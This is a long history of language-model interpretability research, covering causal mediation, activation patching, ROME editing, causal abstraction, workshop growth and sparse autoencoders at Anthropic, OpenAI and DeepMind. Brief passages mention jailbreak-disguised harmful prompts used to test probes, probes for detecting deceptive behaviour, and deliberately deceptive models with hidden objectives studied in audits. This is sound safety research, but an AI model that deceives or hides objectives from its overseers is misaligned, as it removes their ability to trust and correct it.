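In 2020 the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) gave interpretability its own track. The programme chairs thought that understanding the best models had become critical as researchers competed to improve performance (ACL, 2020). The track accepted 29 of its 95 submissions (ACL, *General Conference Statistics*, 2020). Its acceptance rate of 30.5% was above the conference's 22.7%, but it received less than 3% of all submissions. Interpretability was still a small part of NLP, though much larger than circuits research, which had one main team.

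### Two experiments from the spring of 2020

About a month after *Zoom In*, two groups of NLP researchers released experiments that tested what parts of a transformer do by changing them.

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) looked for the parts of GPT-2 that make it associate nurses with women. It used mediation analysis, an existing method for separating the different ways a treatment can work. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects their health. Mediation analysis separates the drug's direct effect from its effect through the aspirin. In GPT-2, a change to the text corresponds to the drug, and a neuron or attention head corresponds to the aspirin.

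In one example, the model continued "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4% of the time. Vig and colleagues measured bias by the ratio

y = p(he) / p(she),

which is about 0.14 here. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised it to about 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change, (13.1 − 0.14) / 0.14, or about 93. They then measured two further effects for each neuron:

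- **Indirect effect:** Keep "nurse" in the sentence, but set the neuron to the value it has for "man". The change in y shows how much of the effect passes through that neuron.
- **Direct effect:** Change the word to "man", but hold the neuron at its value for "nurse".

Vig and colleagues found that a relatively small number of components accounted for much of the bias, and that larger models were more biased. They could also run the same sentence under both conditions, an advantage over a drug trial, where a doctor can't observe what would have happened to the same patient under the other treatment.

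In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020), Geiger, Richardson and Potts asked whether a model had learned a particular algorithm. They used BERT, a Google language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. "They are holding flowers" implies "they are holding plants", but when "not" is added to both sentences, the second implies the first. After training on standard examples, BERT got 94.4% of the new test cases without negation right but only 2.2% of those with it, so it was almost entirely ignoring "not". After further training on negated sentences, it got 90% right on words it had not seen with "not".

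The researchers suspected that BERT now determined which of the two words was broader and then reversed the relation if it found "not". Probe results were consistent with this but could not show that BERT used the relation. The researchers therefore changed BERT's internal states and checked whether its answers changed as the algorithm predicted. The answers did so for large subsets of the examples, and the researchers concluded that BERT had at least partially learned the algorithm.

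### Forums on one side, conferences on the other

When circuits research began, many machine learning researchers treated computer vision as the centre of their field. Saphra found that more than three times as many papers at ICML 2020 cited the main vision conference as cited any ACL conference, so a vision researcher could easily have missed the BlackboxNLP workshop.

Olah's group turned to language models in 2021, but mechanistic interpretability and NLP researchers had little contact for another two years. Until mid-2023, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, most mechanistic interpretability researchers shared their work on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in chat groups, or at invitation-only workshops. Many had entered the field from outside NLP, or even outside machine learning, because they feared that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Some people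 in AI safety opposed publishing interpretability research because they thought it might help companies build more dangerous models.

Many NLP researchers didn't know this community existed. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that the newcomers may have mistaken these researchers' absence from the forums for a lack of interest. The popular guides newcomers read often began their history of language model research in 2021 or 2022, which left out BlackboxNLP's first years.

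Mechanistic interpretability researchers began submitting to general machine learning conferences in 2023, but mostly avoided specialised NLP conferences. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the BlackboxNLP workshop, publicly invited them to submit there, and the workshop held a panel that year to bring the mechanistic interpretability and NLP communities together. Nanda, who took part, conceded that his community's outreach had not extended to NLP venues. ACL's rules on posting papers before review had also discouraged submissions, but ACL relaxed them by 2024.

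### Who invented activation patching?

When the newcomers did publish, NLP researchers complained that the papers ignored earlier work. Jacob Andreas joked in 2023 about "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Belinkov welcomed one new paper but wrote that it failed to engage with about five years of research on its subject.

Activation patching is the clearest case of an earlier technique being credited to a later paper. Nanda's glossary credited it to the 2022 ROME paper, but Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that Vig and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues had already applied it to neural networks in 2020. Vig and colleagues took a neuron's value from a run on "man" and put it into a run on "nurse", which is the same operation as patching an activation from a sentence about the Louvre into one about the Prado. Meng and colleagues, who wrote the ROME paper, knew the earlier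 work well, because Belinkov had co-written both that paper and the one by Vig and colleagues.

The newcomers also did original work. Earlier studies had described individual attention heads, but Olsson and colleagues explained how pairs of heads work together. Redwood's researchers introduced path patching. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who made the case for the older community in detail, also credited the newer one with making the subject as a whole newly popular, and said its energy and resources should not be taken for granted.

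Part of the dispute concerns credit, which authors can correct with citations. By 2024, the organisers of the first mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML, including Nanda, were citing Vig and colleagues for activation patching. Overlooking earlier warnings can do more damage than omitting a citation. NLP researchers had learned by 2018 that a probe can succeed on a random network, and people who rediscovered probes without reading that literature risked mistaking a probe's success for evidence of what a network had learned. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that sparse autoencoders, which also had precedents in NLP research on sparse representations, need causal tests for similar reasons.

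Not all the complaints fit the story of two communities. Belinkov's comment was about a paper on "representation engineering" by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. The ICML organisers listed representation engineering as a *non-mechanistic* baseline, so people outside the circuits community could evidently overlook the NLP literature too.

### Why established researchers took the name

NLP researchers began to describe their own work as mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this mainly to incentives. Professors need students, and Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech had observed that PhD applicants were most excited about mechanistic interpretability. Researchers also need grants, and charities were offering them. Using the name showed that a researcher was taking part in the newer community's discussions. Saphra and Wiegreffe also mention the free pizza at meals where student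 societies at some elite universities discussed the subject.

Their evidence is mostly personal knowledge and public comments, so it can't show how many researchers changed their vocabulary for these reasons. Some may simply have decided the term described their work. But the movement of researchers fits the account. Saphra spoke on the ICML panel in 2024, Wiegreffe helped organise a mechanistic interpretability workshop in 2025, and Andreas joined the senior committee of another that year.

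Academic researchers also took up ideas from industry labs. BlackboxNLP's *Accepted Papers* page lists 28 full papers for 2025, including a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, a method Anthropic had popularized.

### Finding a fact and changing it

The ROME paper, by Kevin Meng, David Bau, Alex Andonian and Belinkov, is the best-known university contribution from this period. Its name stands for Rank-One Model Editing. The researchers first looked for the place where a GPT model recalls a fact, using a form of activation patching they called causal tracing:

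1. Give the model "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save its activations. It predicts "Seattle".
2. Run it again, but add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls, because the model can no longer tell which building the sentence is about.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one saved activation, at one layer and one token. Measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.
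4. Do this for every layer and token, and average the results over many facts.

Middle-layer activations at the last token of the subject's name had a large effect, most of which came from the MLP blocks rather than the attention heads. Late-layer activations at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, were also important. The researchers concluded that the middle MLP blocks recall facts about a subject and that attention later carries those facts to the end of the sentence.

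To change a fact, they treated one weight matrix W in an MLP block as a lookup table. A list of numbers k, the key, identifies the subject, and Wk, the value, contains what the model recalls about it. Suppose the aim is to make the model place the Space Needle in Paris. The researchers averaged the key k* for "Space Needle" over several contexts and searched for a value v* that made the model answer "Paris". They then replaced W with

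W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*),

where C describes how keys vary and overlap in ordinary text. Multiplying W′ by k* gives exactly v*, so the table now returns the new fact. C makes the change as small as possible for other keys. In the simplest case, where C is the identity matrix and k* has length 1, a key k receives k*·k times the change. A subject whose key is at right angles to k* is unaffected, while one with an overlap of 0.1 gets a tenth of the change.

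The edited models usually gave the new answer to rephrased questions too, and their answers about other subjects mostly stayed the same. This seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found where the model stored the fact. But the organisers of the ICML workshop pointed to later research in which editing methods often had unintended side effects, especially in larger models.

Peter Hase and colleagues questioned the connection between tracing and editing in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers where tracing finds the strongest effects. Hase and colleagues compared tracing effects with editing success for individual facts and found almost no relationship. They could edit facts in layers that tracing had not picked out, and the choice of layer predicted an edit's success far better than the tracing result did.

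A successful edit is therefore weak evidence of where the fact was originally stored. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so a change in one layer can override what another contributes. Causal tracing still shows that restoring certain activations brings back the answer, but information can pass through an activation without being stored in nearby weights. The finding also weakens the common argument that interpretability is useful because engineers need to locate a behaviour before they can change it.

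### A definition of a correct explanation

Geiger and others developed the idea behind the BERT experiment into causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated network. The researcher proposes an algorithm A and matches one of its variables, Z, to a set of activations, z, in the network N. The test uses two inputs, a base b and a source s:

N(b, with z taken from s) = A(b, with Z taken from s).

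If this holds for every pair of inputs, the algorithm abstracts the network with respect to that variable. When an algorithm has several variables, researchers also test combinations of them. Real networks rarely match the algorithm on every pair, so researchers usually report the share of pairs for which the two agree.

BERT's treatment of negation shows why the test is demanding. The base input is "they are not holding plants, so they are not holding flowers", and the source input is "they are holding flowers, so they are holding plants". Both inferences are valid, but they differ in the variable Z, which records whether the first or second noun is broader. If the researcher copies Z from the source to the base, the algorithm reverses it because of "not" and judges the inference invalid. The network should also judge it invalid when the corresponding activation is copied. Copying an activation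 that stored only the final answer would leave the judgement unchanged, because both original answers were "valid".

Redwood's causal scrubbing also tests an explanation by swapping activations, but with causal abstraction, researchers specify precisely which algorithm the network should match. They still have to decide which algorithm to propose, where to look for its variables, and how much agreement is enough.

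University researchers have also worked on comparing methods. *MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* tests how well methods find circuits and the variables of an algorithm inside a network. ICML lists 23 people for it, including Bau, Belinkov, Geiger and Wiegreffe, who together represent both communities. Bau's group also runs a shared facility for experiments on large models. Its spring 2026 course put doctoral students from other subjects in teams with computer scientists and a mentor from the lab to study how language models encode concepts from those subjects (Northeastern University, 2026).

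### Workshops, 2024 to 2026

The first ICML workshop on mechanistic interpretability, held in Vienna in July 2024, accepted 93 papers. Five of its seven organisers worked or studied at universities. Bau gave the first talk. Asma Ghandeharioun, who had co-written the study with Hase, spoke later that day, as did Olah, by video. The organisers wrote that industry and academia still seemed to have separate lines of work, with slightly different notation and terminology.

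A month later Bau and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark held a regional meeting at Northeastern. NEMI's *New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Series* (2024) advertised it mainly to researchers in the area. Students did much of the organising, and submissions needed only a 500-word abstract. The meeting became an annual event. According to Boston University's *BU Hosts The 3rd New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2026), the 2026 meeting moved to Boston University and drew people from California, Britain and the Netherlands. The start-up Goodfire was one of its two sponsors.

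A dash in the table means the organisers' announcements contain no figure. The committee details for the later meetings come from NEMI (2025), NEMI (2026) and NeurIPS (2025), another leading machine learning conference. The NeurIPS attendance figure comes from Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for the 2026 ICML workshop, in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*.

| Meeting | Organisers | Papers | People |
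|---|---|---|---|
| BlackboxNLP, Brussels, 2018 | Linzen, Chrupała and Alishahi | 75 submitted | More than 600 signed up |
| ICML, Vienna, 2024 | Barez, Geva, Chan, Geiger, Yin, Nanda and Tegmark | 93 accepted | — |
| New England, 2024 | Bau and Tegmark, with four students | — | — |
| New England, 2025 | Bau, Andreas, Lakkaraju and Kim, with four students | — | — |
| NeurIPS, 2025 | Nanda, Wattenberg, Wiegreffe, Geiger and others | — | More than 600 attended |
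| ICML, Seoul, 2026 | Lee and Arcuschin Moreno (proposal) | — | — |
| New England, 2026 | Mueller, Crovella, Rott Shaham and Saphra, with five students | More than 100 submitted | Nearly 300 attended |

Mechanistic interpretability has regular academic meetings and enough researchers to fill them. The New England meeting is perhaps the best evidence, because nearly 300 people came even though it wasn't attached to a large conference. At ICML in 2024, by contrast, anyone registered for the conference's workshops could attend.

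Workshop numbers are of limited use for measuring growth. BlackboxNLP had about as many sign-ups in 2018 as the NeurIPS workshop had attendees in 2025, but sign-ups are not attendance, and NeurIPS is a much larger conference. Submissions and accepted papers aren't comparable either. The workshops also changed what they would accept. Nanda welcomed work that was not "traditional" mechanistic interpretability in *Mechanistic interpretability workshop happening at ICML 2024* (2024), and the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Reminder* (2025) announced an "expanded scope".

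Adding up papers from different workshops would count some of them twice. *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2026) invited papers that the main conference had already accepted or that NeurIPS was still reviewing. Machine learning as a whole was also growing quickly. ICML (2026) received 247 workshop proposals, up from about 150 a year earlier, and chose 44. The mechanistic interpretability workshop was among the 44, which shows that the subject could compete for attention, but not that it was growing faster than other subjects.

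Growth was also uneven across subjects. The organisers of a workshop at CVPR 2025, the leading computer vision conference, described mechanistic interpretability as "underutilized" in computer vision, although the Circuits thread had begun with an image classifier. In language research, some of the apparent growth came from relabelling existing kinds of work. A researcher who submitted a probing study to BlackboxNLP in 2018 and a similar one to the NeurIPS workshop in 2025 would count as a newcomer to mechanistic interpretability without having changed fields.

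## Sparse autoencoders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published its first study of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), an interpretability method, in October 2023. OpenAI followed in June 2024, and Google DeepMind released a free collection of SAEs that August. In March 2025, DeepMind's team announced that it would put less effort into SAEs because they kept performing worse than simpler methods.

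Anthropic had first hoped to train models without superposition, whose neurons would be easy to read. Bricken and colleagues spent a long time on this before deciding that it could not work. They gave the example of a model with one neuron, which is either on or off. Every text in the example has one of four equally common features, A to D, and each feature is followed by a different word. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts the next word correctly for A but divides its probability equally among three words the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always divides its probability between two words, and its loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron with two meanings, even without superposition. The researchers concluded that they would have to look for features in models that had already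 been trained.

### Rewriting activations as a few features

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. It takes a list of activations, x, and computes

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e), and x′ = W_d f + b_d.

The list f has one entry for each feature, showing how active that feature is. The columns of W_d are the features' directions, b_e and b_d are lists of constants, and x′ is the SAE's reconstruction of x. Training reduces

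‖x − x′‖² + λ Σ f_i.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty, weighted by λ, that keeps most entries of f at zero. Each direction has length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the entries of f smaller.

As an invented example, suppose a model has two neurons and represents two features, French text and legal text. French has the direction (1, 0) and legal has (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron responds to both, so it is polysemantic. An SAE can separate them with

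f_French = ReLU(x₁ − 0.75x₂), and f_legal = ReLU(1.25x₂).

An English contract produces the activations (0.6, 0.8). The SAE computes 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for the French feature and 1 for the legal feature, and its reconstruction is again (0.6, 0.8). A French contract produces (1.6, 0.8), and the SAE computes 1 for both features.

An SAE that copied the two neurons would reconstruct everything equally well, but its penalty for the English contract would be (0.6 + 0.8)λ = 1.4λ, compared with λ for the SAE that learned the features. The penalty therefore leads training to the features. Real SAEs usually have many more features than the model has neurons, so they can't separate every mixture exactly. They rely on few features being active at once, and on negative entries in b_e to filter out weak false readings.

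The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate how active a feature is, which researchers call shrinkage. For the English contract, (1 − f)² + λf is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2, so if λ is 0.2 the SAE gives f = 0.9 instead of 1. The penalty can also favor features that the model doesn't have. If French contracts are common and the SAE has a feature to spare, using a separate "French contract" feature adds a penalty of about 1.79λ, while using the two real features adds 2λ.

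The underlying problem, dictionary learning, dates from the 1990s. In 2021 Zeyu Yun and colleagues applied it to a transformer, and in 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge reported on SAEs as a possible solution to superposition. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues built on that report in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), which came out a few weeks before Anthropic's study. By May 2024, Cunningham was publishing research at Anthropic.

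### Towards Monosemanticity

Bricken and colleagues chose a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, which they called perhaps the simplest language model that nobody understood. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on eight billion samples of its activations, and mostly studied one with 4,096.

One of its features responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up only 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. The most similar neuron responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so someone examining the model neuron by neuron would have missed the feature. When the researchers switched the feature off, the model got worse at predicting Arabic. An SAE for a second model, which differed only in its random starting point, had a nearly identical feature.

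The team had picked that feature because it was easy to check. To judge the typical feature, co-author Adam Jermyn scored examples from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The score reflected how confidently he could explain the examples and how well they fitted his explanation, and the team regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, with 0 meaning that he could not form a hypothesis.

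The team also had its chatbot Claude write an explanation of each feature and then use that explanation to guess which words the feature made more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, against 50% by chance. Both tests favoured features, but judgments from a single annotator who works on the project are weak evidence of how interpretable the features are in absolute terms.

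Bricken and colleagues found it harder to establish how much of the model the features explained. When they replaced the neurons' activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the benefit it gets from its neurons. With the largest SAE, which had 131,072 features, it kept 94.5%. They warned against reading too much into these percentages. They expected a long tail of rare features, so each further percentage point would probably take more features than the last.

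### From one layer to Claude and GPT-4

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic's customers were already using. Many researchers had doubted that it would work on a commercial model. The team trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. Fewer than 300 features were active on a typical token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variation in the activations.

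The features were more abstract than those in the one-layer model. One responded to programming errors, including division by zero and a misspelled variable name in three programming languages, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the researchers set this feature to a high value, Claude invented an error message for code that had no error. When they set it to a large negative value, Claude predicted the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug. Such experiments are better evidence of what a feature represents than the examples that activate it most strongly, because the SAE was not trained on the feature's effects on Claude's answers. The best-known experiment made Claude describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

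The team used a stronger model, Claude 3 Opus, for most of its scoring. The model rated how well passages matched the proposed explanations of four hand-picked features. Passages that activated a feature strongly matched its explanation well, and those that activated it more weakly matched less closely. In a comparison of 100 random features and 100 random neurons, Claude 3 Opus explained the features significantly better. The researchers had more trouble determining whether a feature responds every time its concept appears. This matters for safety because a feature that misses most deception would be a poor way to detect it.

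In the largest SAE, 65% of the features were dead, meaning they stayed inactive over ten million tokens. The researchers thought they were probably missing the great majority of Claude's features. They also had no objective way to tell whether the features they had found were the right ones, because training rewards accurate reconstruction and sparsity rather than interpretability.

OpenAI published its own study 16 days later. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. They replaced the sparsity penalty with a simpler rule called TopK, which keeps the k most active features for each token and sets the others to zero. This avoids the shrinkage that the penalty caused. They also found ways to reduce the number of dead features, which made up only 7% of the features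 in the GPT-4 SAE.

OpenAI's "Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" (2024) may have been most useful for its stricter test of SAE quality. When the SAE's reconstructions replaced GPT-4's real activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The same SAE scored 98.2% on the older measure, which compares the loss with what happens when the activations are deleted. Deleting the residual stream does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction looks excellent by comparison.

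Gao and colleagues also showed how automated scoring can overrate an explanation. One feature responded to "stop" only in phrases such as "don't stop", but the explanation "the word stop" still scored highly. They acknowledged that many activations of the GPT-4 features did not yet have a single clear meaning. OpenAI added in its announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), that a full map of a leading model might need billions or trillions of features.

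### The people behind the two studies

Anthropic's studies came from the team that Olah had built since 2021. Shan Carter, who had founded Distill with him, was an author of both. Monte MacDiarmid, whom Open Philanthropy had funded in 2022, was also an author of the Claude study, so Anthropic was by then hiring from the field that grants had helped to create.

The OpenAI researchers belonged to the Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems more capable than people. Gabriel Goh and Alec Radford, who co-wrote the paper, had worked with Olah on CLIP's neurons. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, were also co-authors, but both had left OpenAI within the month before the paper appeared (Willison, 2024, *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4*). The paper includes thanks to another manager, David Farhi, for supporting the work after they left.

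At DeepMind, Neel Nanda's team included Tom Lieberum and Arthur Conmy, who had both worked on earlier circuits studies.

### The price of a dictionary

The computation needed to train an SAE grows roughly with the number of features times the amount of data. By that rule, OpenAI's GPT-4 SAE took about 20,000 times as much computation as the 4,096-feature SAE for the one-layer model. The true ratio is probably higher, because GPT-4's activation vectors are surely longer.

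Larger SAEs also need more data. Gao and colleagues found that for GPT-4, the number of training tokens needed grew with the number of features to the power of about 0.65. Doubling the features therefore takes about 1.6 times the data and 3.1 times the computation. Going from 16 million features to 16 billion would take nearly 90,000 times the computation, and they expected data needs to eventually grow even faster. Templeton and colleagues thought that finding every feature in every layer of Claude 3 Sonnet would take much more computation than training the model had. They called this untenable and thought much more efficient algorithms were needed.

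Checking the features is also expensive. Bricken and colleagues considered testing how well written explanations captured 100,000 features by having a language model predict the features' activity from them. They estimated that this would cost between $12,500 and $25,000 for a single 4,096-token passage at 2023 prices.

Few universities could pay for work on this scale, and outsiders could not have repeated the Claude or GPT-4 studies because the models' activations were secret. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) addressed both problems by releasing SAEs trained on Gemma 2, a family of models that Google lets anyone download. These SAEs used JumpReLU, which sets an activation to zero if it is below a threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

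| Study | Model | Where the SAEs were applied | What outsiders could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer transformer | Its 512 neurons | Web pages for browsing features |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | The middle of the model | Web pages for browsing features |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 and GPT-2 small | One late layer of GPT-4 | Code, SAEs for GPT-2 small and a feature viewer |
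| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 | Every layer of the models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and some layers of the one with 27 billion | The SAEs themselves, a tutorial and an online demonstration |

Researchers outside the three labs had already trained some SAEs. Joseph Bloom had released a set for GPT-2 small, and in March 2024 he and Johnny Lin announced Neuronpedia, a website for SAE research that later hosted the Gemma Scope demo. Gemma Scope let outside researchers study much larger models without first training an SAE, and test one another's claims on the same features. Experiments on these free SAEs soon produced evidence against the method.

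### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

DeepMind's team had put a lot of work into SAEs and wanted to know whether they were useful. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported testing them on a practical task, detecting when a user asks a chatbot for something harmful. They argued that a method that brought researchers closer to ambitious goals, such as catching a deceptive model, should already let them do something new on an easier task.

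They thought probes built on SAE features might work better than ordinary linear probes on unfamiliar data. An ordinary linear probe uses all the activations, so it can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. A probe that uses only a few SAE features should have less opportunity to do so, and might rely on the concepts that matter.

The experiment used the chat version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters:

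1. The researchers collected harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless ones from another. They disguised some of the harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are wordings that trick a chatbot into answering. They also wrapped some alarming text in innocent instructions, such as asking how many words it contained.
2. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts. One kind used the model's activations directly, and the others used between one and 50 SAE features.
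3. They tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and innocent instructions that the probes had not seen.

The researchers scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The ordinary probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single SAE feature could fit even the training prompts. A probe with about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what they had predicted.

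They had trained the original SAEs on ordinary text, so to make the comparison fair, they trained them further on conversations. This closed only about half of the gap. They also trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the real activations. Its score fell by about 0.001 on the training prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the SAE had evidently discarded information that helps a probe generalise.

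Smith and colleagues could not tell which of several explanations was right. Gemma might not represent harmful intent as one concept, or even as a simple combination of a few. The SAEs might have missed the relevant features or learned them badly. The task also left SAEs almost no room to show an advantage, because the competing method scored 0.999. The test is better evidence that SAEs were unnecessary for this task than that they are worse in general.

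The SAEs did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. An early version of an SAE probe relied on a feature for question marks, which led them to notice that only their harmless examples contained questions. They corrected this and other accidental differences before the final comparison. The correction also helped the ordinary probe, which might otherwise have learned the same false clues.

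### Why one result led to a change of direction

The team called its own result disheartening but not enough to justify changing course, and it was also influenced by failures elsewhere. Researchers at Apollo Research had found that ordinary probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. Other groups had reported poor results when they used SAEs to remove knowledge from a model. AxBench, a 2025 comparison by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, gave negative results for steering with SAEs (changing a model's behaviour by adjusting its activations).

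*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of probes. Across many datasets, SAE probes rarely beat ordinary ones, and did so mainly when many of the training labels were wrong. The researchers, who had wanted SAEs to win, wrote in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that an SAE repeatedly looked promising until they found a strong rival method that erased its advantage. Two of them, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, were also on DeepMind's team, so this study and DeepMind's are not fully independent.

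Anthropic researchers, however, found that SAEs had a slight advantage in detecting prompts about the misuse of biology, where the clues may be scattered through a long text. Kantamneni and colleagues later found that a more sophisticated kind of probe could often match this advantage.

DeepMind's team paused its basic research on improving SAEs. It still thought they would be useful in some situations, particularly for investigating mysterious failures. But it no longer expected them to be a "game-changer" and suspected the field had invested too much in them. It chose instead to study how further training changes a model, models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive, and models that reason at length before answering.

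### Features of the model or of the text?

Researchers ran a second group of tests to check whether SAEs find anything that a model has learned. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had worried that an SAE might find the patterns of language itself in the activations of any network that processes text. They randomly shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many of its features responded to a single word, such as "file" or "nature", and they could make little sense of the others. They concluded that training had given the original model a richer structure.

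People reading the features could tell trained transformers from random ones, but automated scoring may not, a problem described in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). A random network still gives different words different activations, so an SAE can find a feature for the word "file", which is easy to explain. Probes can succeed on untrained networks for much the same reason. A high automated score is therefore weak evidence that a feature plays a part in something the model learned to do. Anthropic's experiments switching features on and off are stronger evidence, because the model's answers changed as expected from the explanations.

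Researchers can also test SAEs on artificial data built from known features, so they can check how many the SAEs recover. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* and found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the features. In a later version of the paper, three of the four leading types of SAE recovered between 7% and 9%, although their reconstructions captured about 71% of the variation in the data.

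The 71% is close to the figure of at least 65% for Claude 3 Sonnet. Real activations may be easier or harder to untangle than the artificial data, so the result doesn't imply that 90% of Claude's features are spurious. But it does mean that a good reconstruction can't show that an SAE has found the right features.

### Searching without a question

Defenders of SAEs accept much of this evidence but dispute what it implies. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts but are especially powerful for finding unknown ones. On this view, the DeepMind test evaluated SAEs on the wrong kind of task. A researcher who wants to detect harmful requests already knows the concept and can collect examples to train an ordinary probe. An SAE needs no labels and may turn up a feature that nobody thought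 to look for.

Templeton and colleagues had made a similar case in 2024, using a model trained on the board game Othello. Researchers first probed the model for whether each square held a black or a white piece, with poor results, because the model instead recorded whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. An SAE would not have started from the assumption that the model tracked color, although it might have failed for other reasons.

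Anthropic's team also compared the two methods when examples were scarce. For several concepts, it built a direction from the same few prompts it had used to find a feature. The team could not interpret any of these directions from the texts that activated them, and most failed to steer Claude as intended. This result is compatible with DeepMind's because DeepMind's probes had thousands of labelled prompts. The ordinary method improves greatly with data, while someone exploring an SAE may need only one good prompt.

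The case for using SAEs for discovery is weaker where people have compared them with other methods. The question-mark feature in DeepMind's data is a good example of finding something nobody was looking for, but Kantamneni and colleagues could find such accidental clues without an SAE, for instance by looking at the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary probe. Anthropic's auditing experiment also left open whether teams needed SAEs to uncover a model's hidden objective. SAEs can clearly help with discovery, but it is less clear how often they find something that a simpler search would miss.

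### The teams by 2026

Anthropic's team stayed closest to the original programme of features and circuits, and OpenAI still had some interpretability research in 2025.

DeepMind's team moved furthest from SAEs with its pragmatic turn in December 2025, but it did not abandon them. In 2025 Google released Gemma Scope 2, which covers all Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters (*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, 2026). The collection adds transcoders, which use sparse features to imitate the computation in part of a model, whereas SAEs only reconstruct its activations. Gemma Scope 2's lead author, Callum McDougall, had contributed to Anthropic's study of Claude and then to DeepMind's report on the failures of SAEs.

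## Public and political attention, 2023 to 2026

Sparse autoencoders also helped mechanistic interpretability reach an audience outside research. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 had led general reporters to cover language models, and in 2023 a few writers covered attempts to look inside them. In May, TechCrunch reported on an OpenAI experiment in which GPT-4 wrote explanations of the neurons in GPT-2. In November, the blogger Scott Alexander, who has a large following in technology, wrote a long explanation of *Towards Monosemanticity* for lay readers. Both pieces probably reached mainly people who already followed AI.

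### A chatbot that talked about a bridge

On 21 May 2024 Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, its study of Claude 3 Sonnet, and The New York Times covered it the same day. Two days later Anthropic let the public try one of the experiments by clicking on a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge on Claude's website and chatting with an altered version of the model. TestingCatalog reproduced the announcement in *Introducing Golden Gate Claude*.

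Claude has a feature that becomes active when the model processes text about the Golden Gate Bridge or a picture of it. When researchers at Anthropic turned that feature up, the model mentioned the bridge in most of its answers. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model would tell a user who asked how to spend $10 to drive across the bridge and pay the toll. If asked for a love story, it would write about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Willison (2024), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, saved the model's recipe for a chocolate-covered Golden Gate Bridge. He noticed that the model was gone about 24 hours after its release, and Anthropic later confirmed that it had been online for 24 hours.

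Anthropic stressed that it had changed only the model's internal activations, without telling Claude to pretend to be a bridge or training it on extra text about bridges. Turning up the feature produced answers about the bridge, which is good evidence that the feature affects what Claude writes and isn't merely active whenever the bridge comes up.

Users could not check this for themselves, because they had no access to Claude's activations and a model with a hidden instruction to bring up the bridge might have given similar answers. The evidence was in the research paper, which the public demonstration illustrated.

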